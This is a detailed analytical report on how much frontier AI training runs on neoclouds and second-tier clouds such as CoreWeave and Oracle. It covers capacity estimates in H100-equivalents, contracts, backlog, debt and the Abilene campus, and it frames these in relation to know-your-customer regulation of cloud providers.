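# Neoclouds and second-tier clouds in frontier AI training: capacity, contracts and regulation

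## What neoclouds are and what their share of training capacity means

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe are among the best known. Hyperscalers are the largest builders of data centres, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The first three also run general clouds, which offer AI chips alongside many other products. Oracle, a database-software company, runs a smaller general cloud, which makes it a second-tier cloud. Frontier developers, which train some of the world's most capable models, get computing from all of these. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few of the chips they use. Nobody publishes a breakdown of AI training by the company that hosts it, and the available figures measure different things.

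The breakdown matters for regulation because know-your-customer (KYC) rules work only if they cover the cloud providers that host the training. These rules require sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify who their customers are and sometimes to report what those customers do. IaaS is rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software.

### Why training takes so many chips

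Training a model means passing an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, batch after batch, so that its predictions improve. Most of these calculations can run side by side, and AI chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) are much better at that than ordinary processors, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the methods page of a research group that tracks AI computing, describes a well-documented case in which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model it released in 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A job that takes 16,000 chips two months would take a single chip about 2,700 years. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the models that followed.

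The chips also need a very fast network between them. Each one works on a slice of the data or of the model, and they must exchange results before the next step can begin, so a slow link leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Many small sites are therefore a poor substitute for one big one. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, write that well-funded AI labs won't piece their computing together from hundreds of small installations.

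A developer can own its cluster, rent one from a hyperscaler, or rent one from a neocloud or second-tier cloud. xAI owned most of its chips before SpaceX bought it and it became SpaceXAI, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mainly use their parent companies' chips. Anthropic has rented mostly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These arrangements often overlap. Meta rents capacity in addition to what it owns, and SpaceX now rents out some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

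### Where neoclouds came from, and why anyone rents from them

Network World (2026) sorts neoclouds into start-ups, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, and cryptocurrency miners that moved into AI, such as IREN and TeraWulf. The groups overlap, since Crusoe began by mining Bitcoin with natural gas that its producers had no good way to sell, according to *The AI Infrastructure Stack*, an online guide to the industry. Mining and AI both need a large electricity supply and cooling for densely packed hardware, so miners already had much of what an AI data centre requires.

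After ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023. An H100 on a one-year rental cost around $3 an hour that year, and prices fell to the low $2s during 2024. According to *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026), an article for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, Microsoft could not add GPUs quickly enough for OpenAI's work on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it leased capacity from CoreWeave and Lambda. Hyperscalers thus became some of the neoclouds' biggest customers, even though the two compete.

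One reason to rent from a neocloud is early access to chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips, which gives Nvidia a motive to cultivate other buyers, and Christian argues that it steers its newest products to neoclouds for this reason. Nvidia also helps neoclouds borrow. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief described a scheme in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity, whether or not Nvidia uses it, so that lenders will finance the rest. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements directly with neoclouds by November, though by then it was becoming more selective about which ones it supported.

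It is unclear how much early access is still worth. Burch and Margulies report that by June 2026 a buyer could get new Nvidia servers in 8 to 16 weeks, and they call chip scarcity a misconception. Two months later, Nvidia told investors that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its fiscal year 2028. Perhaps both are right, and a small operator can buy a few racks fairly easily while a buyer of hundreds of thousands of chips still has to wait.

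Electricity looks like the stronger reason. Burch and Margulies write that utilities across North America quote waits of four to seven years for a grid connection, which former miners already have. This largely explains why neoclouds are faster. Christian writes that a hyperscaler needs two to four years for a large new data centre, while a neocloud can deploy 80,000 GPUs in "weeks". The comparison is unfair to hyperscalers, because the "weeks" can only refer to installing chips in a finished building that has power. But a provider that already has such a building can still get chips running sooner, which is what matters to a tenant in a hurry.

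Christian also gives a financial motive. If demand for AI cools, the neocloud, not the hyperscaler, is left with the ageing chips. However, neoclouds mostly sell on take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays the agreed price even for capacity it leaves idle. A hyperscaler that signs such a contract for five years still bears the risk of weak demand during that time.

The neocloud business has grown very fast, though its size depends on who counts as a neocloud. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter, over three times the figure a year earlier. But Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* counts OpenAI as a neocloud, including its chatbot subscriptions. If the same definition applies to the $25 billion, a good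 part of that revenue does not come from renting out chips. OpenAI appears below only as a customer.

### Is Oracle a hyperscaler?

Oracle counts itself as a hyperscaler. *What Is a Hyperscale Cloud?* (Chen, 2026), an article on Oracle's website, lists a "Big 4" of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Meta is missing because it has no cloud division. Epoch AI's notes on its chip-ownership data apply the term to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta "and sometimes Oracle". Epoch AI does include Oracle in its estimate of who owns the world's AI computing capacity, which found that the five companies together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

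Other analysts put Oracle with the challengers. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, and lists Oracle among the fastest-growing "tier two" providers, alongside CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) also leaves Oracle out of its "Big Three". Zhang and Liu (2026), in *海内外云厂商发展与现状（四）*, a report on neoclouds for the Chinese brokerage Guosen Securities, go further and assign Oracle the same business model as CoreWeave and Nebius. They say all three companies use both their own and leased data centres, depend on orders from a few giant customers, and need to borrow heavily to expand.

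Oracle can reasonably be counted as either a hyperscaler or a challenger. It sells a range of services similar to Amazon's, but its expansion for AI looks more like CoreWeave's. The choice greatly affects any estimate of who hosts training, because Oracle is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. The challengers look small without Oracle and much bigger with it, so the estimates in later sections count it separately.

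### H100-equivalents and megawatts

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second with the Nvidia H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Actual performance varies with the job. The unit also doesn't show whether the chips share a network, which matters a great deal for training.

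Companies more often disclose electricity than chips. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment in a data centre, excluding cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI allows about 1,453 watts of IT power for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100 megawatts (MW) can run about 69,000 of them. Newer chips do more per watt. For the mix of Nvidia generations that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, the rate is about 945 H100-equivalents per MW, so:

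100 MW × 945 = 94,500 H100-equivalents

Some published figures give the power draw of the whole site instead. Epoch AI assumes a site may draw 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power, so 100 MW of site power would support only about 56,000 to 86,000 H100-equivalents.

### Four meanings of "share"

Fellside, an invented neocloud, owns 1 million H100-equivalents and rents 600,000 of them to frontier developers. The developers use 450,000 of those for research and training, and the other 150,000 to run finished models for users. One cluster of 150,000 among the 450,000 is training the model a developer will release next. Fellside has also signed contracts to supply 4 million more over the coming years. The world totals in the table are invented too.

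| Quantity, in H100-equivalents | Fellside | All providers | Fellside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1 million | 20 million | 5% |
| Capacity in use by frontier developers | 600,000 | 6 million | 10% |
| Capacity in use for R&D | 450,000 | 3 million | 15% |
| Capacity in use for final training runs | 150,000 | 300,000 | 50% |
| Capacity contracted for later years | 4 million | 16 million | 25% |

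Someone could truthfully put Fellside's share at 5% or at 50%.

**Chips owned** is the easiest quantity to estimate, because chip makers report their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates it, counting rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. But the count includes chips used to recommend videos or serve small businesses, and chips not yet installed in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. It also estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of those running.

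**Capacity in use by frontier developers** excludes those other customers, but it includes both R&D compute, which is used for experiments and training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between the two. A provider that hosts only chatbot traffic can therefore have a large share of this capacity without hosting any training.

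**Capacity used for R&D or a final training run** is the measure closest to what a rule about training would need to cover. The R&D share and the final-run share can differ widely, as Fellside's 15% and 50% do. A final training run produces a released model and uses only part of a developer's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. The final-run share is also unstable. If Fellside's customer moves its next run to another host, Fellside's share drops from 50% to zero, even though it still owns the same chips.

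**Capacity contracted for later years** makes the biggest headlines. Providers distinguish active power, which is already running, from contracted power, which they have secured by agreement but not fully built. Contracted power can far exceed active power. Nvidia said in August 2026 that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to roughly 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) of Nvidia equipment, whereas OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity from all sources at the end of 2025. Nvidia's neocloud partners had about 3 gigawatts installed at that date, and Nvidia expected them to reach 8 by the end of 2026. The financial equivalent of contracted power is backlog, the revenue a provider expects from signed contracts for service it has not yet delivered. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a warning from Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm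 GlobalData, that turning backlog into revenue takes tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, and that the capacity may never arrive if lenders pull back.

Resale complicates all of these. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells some of it to its own customers. Suppose that frontier developers rent 200,000 of the 600,000 H100-equivalents they use at Fellside through Microsoft. A tally of the developers' own contracts would then attribute only 400,000 to Fellside, or just under 7% of the total instead of 10%, and would count the other 200,000 as Microsoft's even though they are in Fellside's buildings.

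The share of Nvidia's data-centre sales that goes to non-hyperscale customers is often mistaken for the neocloud share. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, or 44%, which Tunguz calls the "neocloud share". The second group also includes carmakers, banks, drug companies and other businesses that buy chips for themselves. The total excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which would increase the hyperscalers' share. Nvidia has also changed which companies it counts as hyperscale. For the quarter it reported in May 2026, it first put hyperscale sales at $37.9 billion. In August it moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated the figure as $43.1 billion. This reduced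 the other group's share of that quarter's sales from 50% to 43%, although the purchases themselves had not changed.

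## CoreWeave: the largest neocloud and its few large customers

CoreWeave, based in Livingston, New Jersey, began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and now runs the largest neocloud. Epoch AI repeats a third-party estimate, also cited by CoreWeave, that the company is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. It is also the easiest neocloud to study because it has reported its power capacity, backlog and debt every quarter since listing on the stock market in 2025.

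At the end of 2022 CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs and 10 MW of active power. A year later it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW. By the end of 2024 it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW across 32 data centres, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, an article on the company's share prospectus. Active power reached 850 MW at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had doubled to more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW), according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), an analysis of the third-quarter results.

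Revenue has grown even faster. It rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025), and to $5.1 billion in 2025. The company expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

### From megawatts to chips

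CoreWeave's quarterly reports for 2025 gave its power but not its number of GPUs, so Epoch AI estimated the number of GPUs from the power. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, as neoclouds usually do.

The calculation starts from 2024, when CoreWeave disclosed both numbers:

(360 − 70) MW ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all of those GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Hoppers made up 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year, and CoreWeave did not install the next generation, Blackwell, until early 2025. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, so a bit more than half of the 1,472 watts goes to the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI gets almost the same total, 1,454 watts, by taking 1,275 watts per GPU from the specifications of Nvidia's servers and adding 14% for other equipment.

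Each Blackwell chip needs more power than an H100. Epoch AI allows 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for the later B300. A new 100 MW building can therefore power about 68,000 H100s or about 48,000 B200s. Each B200 provides roughly as much computing capacity as 2.5 H100s, so the 48,000 B200s are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

The mix of chips therefore matters a lot, and CoreWeave doesn't publish it. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China. CoreWeave added 60, 50, 120 and 260 MW in the four quarters of 2025, and Epoch AI matches each addition to the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. It uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of the year, because CoreWeave had told investors that about three months passed between buying GPUs and earning money from them. It shortens the lag to 0.8 of a quarter for the third quarter and 0.4,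 or about five weeks, for the fourth. By then CoreWeave was installing well over 100,000 GPUs a quarter at $30,000 to $40,000 or more apiece, and leaving them in storage for three months would have been very expensive.

By this calculation, CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs during 2025 and had 497,000 at the end of the year, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. The GPUs added in 2025 make up about half of the total and provide about two-thirds of the computing capacity.

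Epoch AI's estimate of what CoreWeave owned at that date is higher, at 852,000 H100-equivalents, because it includes chips still waiting for power. CoreWeave had forecast about 1.7 GW for the end of 2026, which meant adding 850 MW that year. It planned to do 17% to 23% of the year's capital spending in the first quarter, so Epoch AI assigns 145 to 200 MW to that quarter. With a five-week lag between buying chips and powering them, CoreWeave would have bought about 40% of that quarter's chips before New Year. Epoch AI's methods page gives this purchase as 79,000 GPUs, but the unit should probably be H100-equivalents. Forty per cent of 145 to 200 MW can power only about 30,000 Blackwells, which are equivalent to 75,000 to 80,000 H100s.

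The Energy Mag reports that CoreWeave's active power rose by nearly 500 MW in the second quarter of 2026, to 1.5 GW. The company must therefore have had just over 1 GW at the end of March, which is within Epoch AI's forecast range for the first quarter.

### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI checks the chip count against revenue. It assumes that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers use 80% of the hours, and that new chips come online steadily within each quarter. These assumptions imply revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But this is weak evidence for the uncertain part of the estimate. CoreWeave itself disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the start of the year, and those would earn $3.5 billion of the estimated revenue. Only the remaining $1.4 billion or so depends on the chips Epoch AI had to infer, so modest errors in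 the assumed prices could hide a sizeable error in the number of those chips.

Another check uses the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle hosts OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 864 H100-equivalents per MW. Applying that rate to all 850 MW of CoreWeave's power gives 734,000, which is 6% below Epoch AI's main estimate. But Abilene's chips are Blackwells, while more than 40% of CoreWeave's power at the time went to older, less efficient Hoppers, so it seems fairer to apply the rate only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025. That lowers the total to about 670,000, which is 14% below the main estimate and well outside Epoch AI's 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. Abilene may have had spare power, which would make its rate misleadingly low. Even so, the published range looks too narrow, because it allows for errors in Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power per chip, but not for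 CoreWeave buying a different mix of chips from other customers.

CoreWeave had added about another 850 MW by September 2026. At Abilene's rate for all capacity added since 2024, it would then have had roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, or roughly 1.7 million at the rate implied by Epoch AI's main estimate for 2025. CoreWeave has also begun to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell, which would raise both figures somewhat.

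### The customers and their contracts

CoreWeave sells most of its capacity on multi-year, take-or-pay contracts and some on demand, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary* (2025). Its large customers include OpenAI and Meta, which train frontier models, and Microsoft, which has also rented capacity on OpenAI's behalf.

Microsoft's spending made CoreWeave large. Blockspace, citing the prospectus, reports that Microsoft paid $1.2 billion in 2024, up from $81 million, and accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

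OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave directly, and in the third quarter of 2025 it expanded its existing arrangement by $6.5 billion. In the same quarter Meta signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that the contract lasts six years. At its full value, it would average about $2.4 billion a year, or 18% of CoreWeave's expected revenue for 2026.

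These sums fit CoreWeave's (2025) results for the quarter, when its backlog almost doubled to more than $55 billion. The backlog was $30 billion three months earlier, and CoreWeave delivered $1.36 billion of service during the quarter, so it must have added about $27 billion. OpenAI and Meta account for up to $20.7 billion of this. The rest would include what Parameter describes as a sixth contract with a hyperscaler. CoreWeave did not name the hyperscaler, but Microsoft is the obvious guess.

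Epoch AI lists CoreWeave among Anthropic's suppliers only from 2026. By then, three of the five leading developers were renting from CoreWeave under their own names.

CoreWeave's revenue still depends on few customers. A limited number of them supplied about 67% of revenue in 2025, according to an annual report passage reproduced in *Primary documents*, an anonymous compilation of the company's disclosures. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer supplied 45% and another 20%. The larger was probably Microsoft, and the other may have been OpenAI or Meta. If the larger was Microsoft, its share has fallen a good deal since 2024, but it could easily be paying more in dollars because CoreWeave has grown so much.

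These percentages are shares of revenue, which may differ from shares of CoreWeave's computing capacity because newer chips give more computing for the money. At the prices in Epoch AI's revenue check, a dollar buys half an hour of an H100-equivalent on Hoppers and about 50 minutes on Blackwells. A customer that supplied 20% of revenue and rented only Blackwells would therefore have as much capacity as one that supplied 34% and rented only Hoppers. The customer behind the 20% could have considerably more than a fifth of CoreWeave's capacity, or somewhat less, depending on which chips it rents.

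The share of CoreWeave's revenue that comes from Microsoft is even harder to interpret. Microsoft has its own models, its cloud customers' work and OpenAI's work to run, and the revenue doesn't show whose models run on CoreWeave's machines.

### Why a $132.5 billion backlog is not capacity

CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, about ten years of revenue at the level expected for 2026. Customers will pay this money over several years, so it does not imply that CoreWeave will have ten times as many chips. The number of chips it covers depends on the rental price. Meta's $14.2 billion would rent about 90,000 Blackwells for six years at $3 an hour each, but only about 68,000 at $4. CoreWeave's management said prices rose by about 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, so a contract signed in the autumn probably buys fewer chips per dollar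 than one signed in the spring.

Backlog is also partly an estimate. According to Fortune (2025), it consists of "remaining performance obligations", the accounting term for services contracted but not yet provided, plus other amounts that CoreWeave expects to count as revenue.

Contracted power is closer to a physical quantity, but it measures what CoreWeave has secured for its data centres, not what it has sold to customers. Backlog and contracted power have grown at different speeds:

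| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 470 MW | 2.2 GW | $30 billion |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | $55.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | $104 billion |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | $132.5 billion |

Between June 2025 and September 2026, CoreWeave's backlog rose from about $14 million per contracted MW to about $29 million. Longer contracts, higher prices or the sale of a larger part of the planned capacity could each explain the rise, and the totals don't show which did. In the last quarter of the period, CoreWeave added more than 900 MW of contracted power but only about 200 MW of active power. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave then raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capital spending but left its forecast for active power unchanged, at just over 1.85 GW by the end of the year. The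 extra revenue must therefore come mainly from higher prices and a more profitable mix of contracts.

CoreWeave has brought contracted power online before. It had 1.3 GW under contract at the end of 2024, when only 360 MW was running, according to NBC San Diego, and its active power passed 1.3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later. Progress has been slower since. CoreWeave had 2.2 GW under contract in June 2025, but it forecasts only a little over 1.85 GW of active power for December 2026, a year and a half later. The newer contracts may take longer still. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the US, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub warns that grid connections and permits there are outside CoreWeave's control.

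CoreWeave relies heavily on other companies' buildings. Its 12-year contract with Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, was worth $10.2 billion by March 2025. In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that an outside developer was late with a data centre. Fortune reported that CoreWeave cut its capital spending for the year, while the customer agreed to a later delivery and kept the full value of its contract. The delay therefore held up new capacity without reducing CoreWeave's backlog.

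The chips don't seem to have caused the delays. Management said CoreWeave deployed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings it needed. It added 120 MW of active power in one quarter and 260 MW in the next. When it disclosed the delay, CoreWeave was already building its own data centre in Pennsylvania, which should make it less dependent on outside developers but will require it to manage the construction risk itself.

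### Borrowing against signed contracts

CoreWeave pays for chips and buildings long before customers pay for most of the service, and it borrows most of the difference. Its debt was $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Interest for the quarter was $846 million, up from $310 million a year earlier and about four times its operating income of $207 million. The net loss was $709 million. The company spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment that quarter, while its operations brought in $2 billion.

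Investors have become nervous about this. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in about a month, and the yields on some of its bonds passed 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at its current price, so 16% means that lenders see a serious risk of not being repaid.

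CoreWeave says its signed contracts support its borrowing. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November 2026 that the company did not intend to issue more unsecured parent-level debt through 2027 "at current yields" and instead planned a new loan tied to a set of customer contracts. Lenders to the parent company rely on CoreWeave's general ability to pay, whereas a lender on a contract-backed loan can rely on payments from a particular customer, which may be far richer than CoreWeave and owes the money even if it leaves the chips idle.

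The expected terms of the new loan give this argument some support, since they suggest that lenders trust the contracts much more than they trust CoreWeave. CoreWeave expects an investment-grade rating for the loan, and Dina cites a Bloomberg report that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half of what the company's junk bonds pay.

But take-or-pay protects CoreWeave when the customer doesn't want the capacity, not when CoreWeave fails to supply it. If a building is late, the payments are late too, while interest on the chips already bought keeps accruing. Nor do the contracts shield the rest of the company from a bad project. About $41.6 billion of the debt is "recourse" debt, which means that lenders can claim against CoreWeave itself if the assets behind a loan fall short. And CoreWeave still doesn't earn enough to cover its interest. The company forecasts interest of $1.05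 billion to $1.15 billion for the last quarter of 2026, and its full-year guidance implies adjusted operating income of only $747 million to $847 million for the same months. (The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay, so it is the more flattering measure.)

Customers are now paying for more of the construction in advance. In the third quarter CoreWeave took in $2.1 billion more in advance payments than it used up by delivering service. That difference was larger than its entire operating cash flow. It expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including over $3 billion for infrastructure already running. According to Wheatley, chief executive Michael Intrator said most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

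Prepayment makes CoreWeave's largest customers less like ordinary tenants, because they help finance the data centre and lose both money and time if CoreWeave gets into trouble. Companies with the most cash are best able to prepay, so CoreWeave's need for prepayments may well keep it dependent on a handful of very large customers, even as it looks for new ones.

### Training or inference?

CoreWeave's figures for power, revenue and backlog do not separate training from inference. Its best-known training result is a speed record on an industry benchmark that covers only a small part of the original training of GPT-3 175B, a language model from 2020. CoreWeave and Nvidia completed the benchmark in under 11 minutes, 29 times faster than the nearest competitor, according to Converge Digest. The result shows that CoreWeave can make thousands of chips work together quickly, which frontier training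 requires, but not that a frontier developer has trained a released model on its cloud.

At the end of 2024 CoreWeave's 32 data centres held about 7,800 GPUs each on average, less than half of the 16,000 that Meta had used for Llama 3 405B. An average site was thus too small for a final training run at the frontier, though it would have been adequate for experiments or for serving chatbot users. Some sites were surely much larger than the average, and the figure is a weaker guide to CoreWeave's sites today because the company has added more than 1.3 GW since.

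The customers' overall use of computing suggests that they use CoreWeave for a mixture of R&D and inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. But neither developer has to use every supplier in the same proportions. OpenAI could, for example, do its largest training runs at Abilene and use CoreWeave mainly for inference, or the other way round.

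The split can also change without a new contract. Epoch AI distinguishes between computing that a developer controls and can move from inference to research when it likes, and computing that a cloud company uses to serve the developer's models to the cloud company's own customers. OpenAI's direct contract with CoreWeave presumably gives it the first kind. Microsoft, which is probably the customer that accounts for 45% of CoreWeave's business, could be renting either kind, or capacity that has nothing to do with OpenAI.

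## Oracle, Crusoe and the Abilene campus used by OpenAI

Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene, Texas, campus used by OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had trained its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. CoreWeave's customers rarely say what they run on its chips, so Abilene is the clearest public case of a frontier developer training a released model outside the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

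### How Oracle became a large host

Oracle's capital spending was about $7 billion in each of 2022 and 2023 and about $11 billion in 2024. It reached about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of what Meta spent in 2025. IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), a consultancy's running summary of press coverage, gives $55.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. Oracle forecasts $90 billion to $95 billion for the following year, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's account of its September 2026 earnings call.

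Oracle doesn't say how much of this spending goes on AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the amount by comparing Oracle with other companies. In 2025 the capital spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle stood in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1, which would give Oracle about 6% of Nvidia's AI chip sales. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centres, so its capital budget doesn't have to cover land and construction, and because Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment.

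The estimate is less certain than the ones for Microsoft or Meta, because analysts have studied Oracle less closely. The main outside figure is from the research firm Omdia, which estimates that Oracle bought 125,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, compared with 485,000 for Microsoft, and that Oracle's purchases made up about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Leasing also let Oracle expand quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch AI, Oracle leased over 2 GW of US data-centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company.

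Capacity under those leases is now coming into service. Wallstreetcn reports that Oracle delivered 850 MW of AI capacity to customers in the quarter to August 2026, with more than 300,000 GPUs. This was nearly three times the capacity delivered in the previous quarter and 73% of that delivered in the previous fiscal year. These figures imply that Oracle delivered about 1.16 GW in that year and about 2 GW over the fifteen months, more than the active power of CoreWeave's entire fleet. Abilene received 131,000 of the quarter's GPUs. More than half went elsewhere, some perhaps to Oracle's other AI customers, which include Chinese companies.

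Oracle had hosted frontier training before Abilene. Elon Musk wrote in July 2024 that xAI had trained its Grok 2 model on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle. xAI chose to build its next, much larger cluster itself, so Oracle lost that work within one generation of models.

### Who does what at Abilene

Crusoe built the eight buildings. Oracle supplies the Nvidia chips and runs them as part of its cloud service, and OpenAI uses them. Electricity comes from gas turbines on the site and from the grid. The same computers can therefore appear in Crusoe's construction figures, Oracle's chip purchases and OpenAI's computing capacity, so adding the three together would count them three times.

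The campus has grown one or two buildings at a time. Each building has 103 MW of IT power and room for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips:

50,000 GB200s × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page that tracks the site, gives this timeline:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
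| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

Most of these dates are inferences from satellite images, company announcements and building permits. For example, Epoch AI checks whether the chillers are in place and how many cars are parked outside. It has had to revise some of its estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational, with half a million H100-equivalents. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which corresponds to two buildings, and Epoch AI changed its estimated date for the other two to late May.

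Even that may be slightly early. Abilene received 131,000 GPUs between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 in that earlier quarter. The two quarters total about 200,000 GPUs, the number needed for four buildings, so Oracle's deliveries closely match Epoch AI's total of six buildings by September. But 69,000 GPUs would have filled fewer than one and a half buildings by the end of May, rather than two.

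The September figure is the most reliable in the table because Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. The November figure is an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked about the same as Building 3 had six months earlier, and Epoch AI assumes that Building 8 took the same seven months to finish. Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on 20 November, so part of the last two buildings may not have been running. The capacity in use that month was between 764,000 and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

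Older figures for Abilene are confusing because they use site power, which includes cooling and lighting. In April, Epoch AI put the half-finished campus at 0.6 GW, but the same four buildings have 412 MW of IT power. The rate of 864 H100-equivalents per MW, which made CoreWeave's fleet look smaller than Epoch AI's main estimate, also seems to be based on site power, since 510,000 H100-equivalents divided by 590 MW of site power gives 864. Dividing by IT power gives about 1,240, which is the fairer rate for CoreWeave if, as Epoch AI assumes, CoreWeave reports IT power. At that rate, the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 would hold about 606,000 H100-equivalents, and its fleet at the end of that year would total about 856,000, which is 10% above Epoch AI's main estimate instead of 14% below it. The same correction raises the lower figure for September 2026 from 1.4 million to about 1.9 million.

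### What OpenAI trained there

On 20 November 2026, Oracle published a statement about its finances that referred to "our Abilene campus, where Astra-6 was trained". OpenAI announced no model under that name. Oracle almost certainly meant GPT-6 Astra. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had told investors in September that GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene.

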